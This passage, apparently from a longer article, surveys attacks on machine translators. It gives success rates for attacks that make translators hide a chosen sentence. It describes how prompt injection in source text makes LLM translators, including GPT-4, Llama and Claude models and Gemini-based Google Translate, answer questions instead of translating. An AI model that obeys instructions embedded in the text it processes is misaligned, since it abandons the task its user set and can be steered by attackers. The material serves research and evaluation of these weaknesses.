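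The success rates come from white-box tests on publicly available translators, using five different hidden sentences:

| Translator | Average success | Four-word hidden sentence | Eleven-word hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, English to French | 76% | 94% | 58% |
| Marian, English to German | 50% | 71% | 14% |
| mBART50, English to French | 71% | 78% | 58% |

The paper also shows the attack working on DeepL, a commercial service, but only in a single example with no success rate.

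Longer sentences were generally harder to hide, though length isn't the only factor. On the French Marian model, the attack succeeded 53% of the time with a five-word sentence containing a code and 81% of the time with a six-word sentence without one. The five-edit allowance may inflate the results for short sentences, since a translator could include a three-word sentence in full and still stay within the limit. Such cases are probably a minority, because adding five tokens to a 27-token translation would give a BLEU of about 0.84 against the original, and the average for the shortest sentence on the French model was 0.96.

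Choosing a natural word barely lowered the attack's success rates. A version of Wallace and colleagues' attack, adapted to search separately for each pair of sentences, had nearly the same success rates but produced much less fluent text.

### Language models that answer instead of translating

A general-purpose language model translates because its prompt contains an instruction to translate. If the source text contains another instruction, the model may follow that one instead. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, and it requires neither gradients nor a surrogate model. A translator that answers a question in the source text instead of translating it has made an error, even though answering would be correct for a chatbot.

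Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested this on models with 61 million to 175 billion parameters. They took 817 factual questions and prefixed each with an instruction to answer it rather than translate it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark. They didn't rely on BLEU, because in one example a good translation scored 23 and an answer to the question scored 39.

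Larger models weren't consistently more reliable. For GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two families of OpenAI models, the share of questions translated from English into German or French peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then fell sharply. Two later OpenAI models of the largest size reversed this decline. The chat versions of Llama 2 got worse and then better as size increased. The ordinary Llama 2 models got worse with size when translating into English, but a single example translation in the prompt prevented this. Models within a family have the same or nearly the same vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain these trends.

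On average, the injected instruction lowered the share of questions translated from 90% to 63% for German to English, and from 73% to 49% for English to German. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that English instructions are more distracting because the models saw more English in training.

The question-mark rule makes errors in both directions. Some T5 models returned blank text, which counted as a failure to translate even though they hadn't answered the question. Some Llama 2 models repeated the English question, which counted as a translation.

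### Comparing three rules on the same outputs

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) repeated the test on the systems in that year's WMT translation competition in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*. They used several measures, including a GPT-4 model that judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows three ways to count failures. The first number in each cell is for ordinary questions, and the second is for questions with an instruction to answer.

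| Type of system | Judged to be an answer | No question mark at the end | Not closer to the correct translation than to a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% → 46% | 2% → 38% | 7% → 37% |
| Language models trained further on translation | 6% → 26% | 2% → 5% | 7% → 26% |
| Online translation services | 7% → 14% | 0% → 6% | 7% → 2% |

By all three measures, general language models often answered the question instead of translating it, even though their prompts included four example translations. For the online services, the judge's figure of 14% is probably too high, because the judge labeled 7% of their outputs as answers even without an injected instruction. For one service translating into Russian, it labeled 19% of the outputs as answers, although more than 99% ended in a question mark and 99% were closer to the correct translation than to any known answer.

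The judge was even less reliable on a more complicated attack that placed a sample question and its answer in the source text. One service's Russian output had a BLEU of 83 against the correct translation, but the judge classified 78% of it as answers and none of it as translations. A faithful translation of that source would contain an answer, which may explain the judge's errors. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

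The target language made a large difference for some models. GPT-4 answered 79% of the questions it should have translated into Russian and 20% of those it should have translated into German. Llama 3 answered 87% and 14%, respectively, while Claude 3 answered nearly all of the questions for both target languages. These rates don't measure how often an attacker could dictate the wording, because any answer counted, right or wrong.

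The developer's prompt also affects how often a model follows injected instructions. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on four tasks, including translation, with six versions of this prompt. When judging a text's sentiment, Qwen3-8B followed injected instructions in 53% of 500 attacks with one of the weaker prompts and in none with the two strongest.

### Google Translate in 2026

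Google switched its translation service to Gemini models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Users soon found that it sometimes answered questions instead of translating them. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on February 7, 2026. The service gave short answers to several factual questions, and it answered one question about the model itself in about half of the attempts. These were one person's informal tests, so they don't show how often such attacks work in general.

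Others had trouble reproducing it. Some readers of the post got ordinary translations a few days later, while another still got answers on a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the problem affected the service's "Advanced" mode and that switching to "Classic" avoided it. From outside, a failed attempt could mean that Google had changed the model or fixed the problem, that the user had reached a different model, or that the same model had happened to respond differently.
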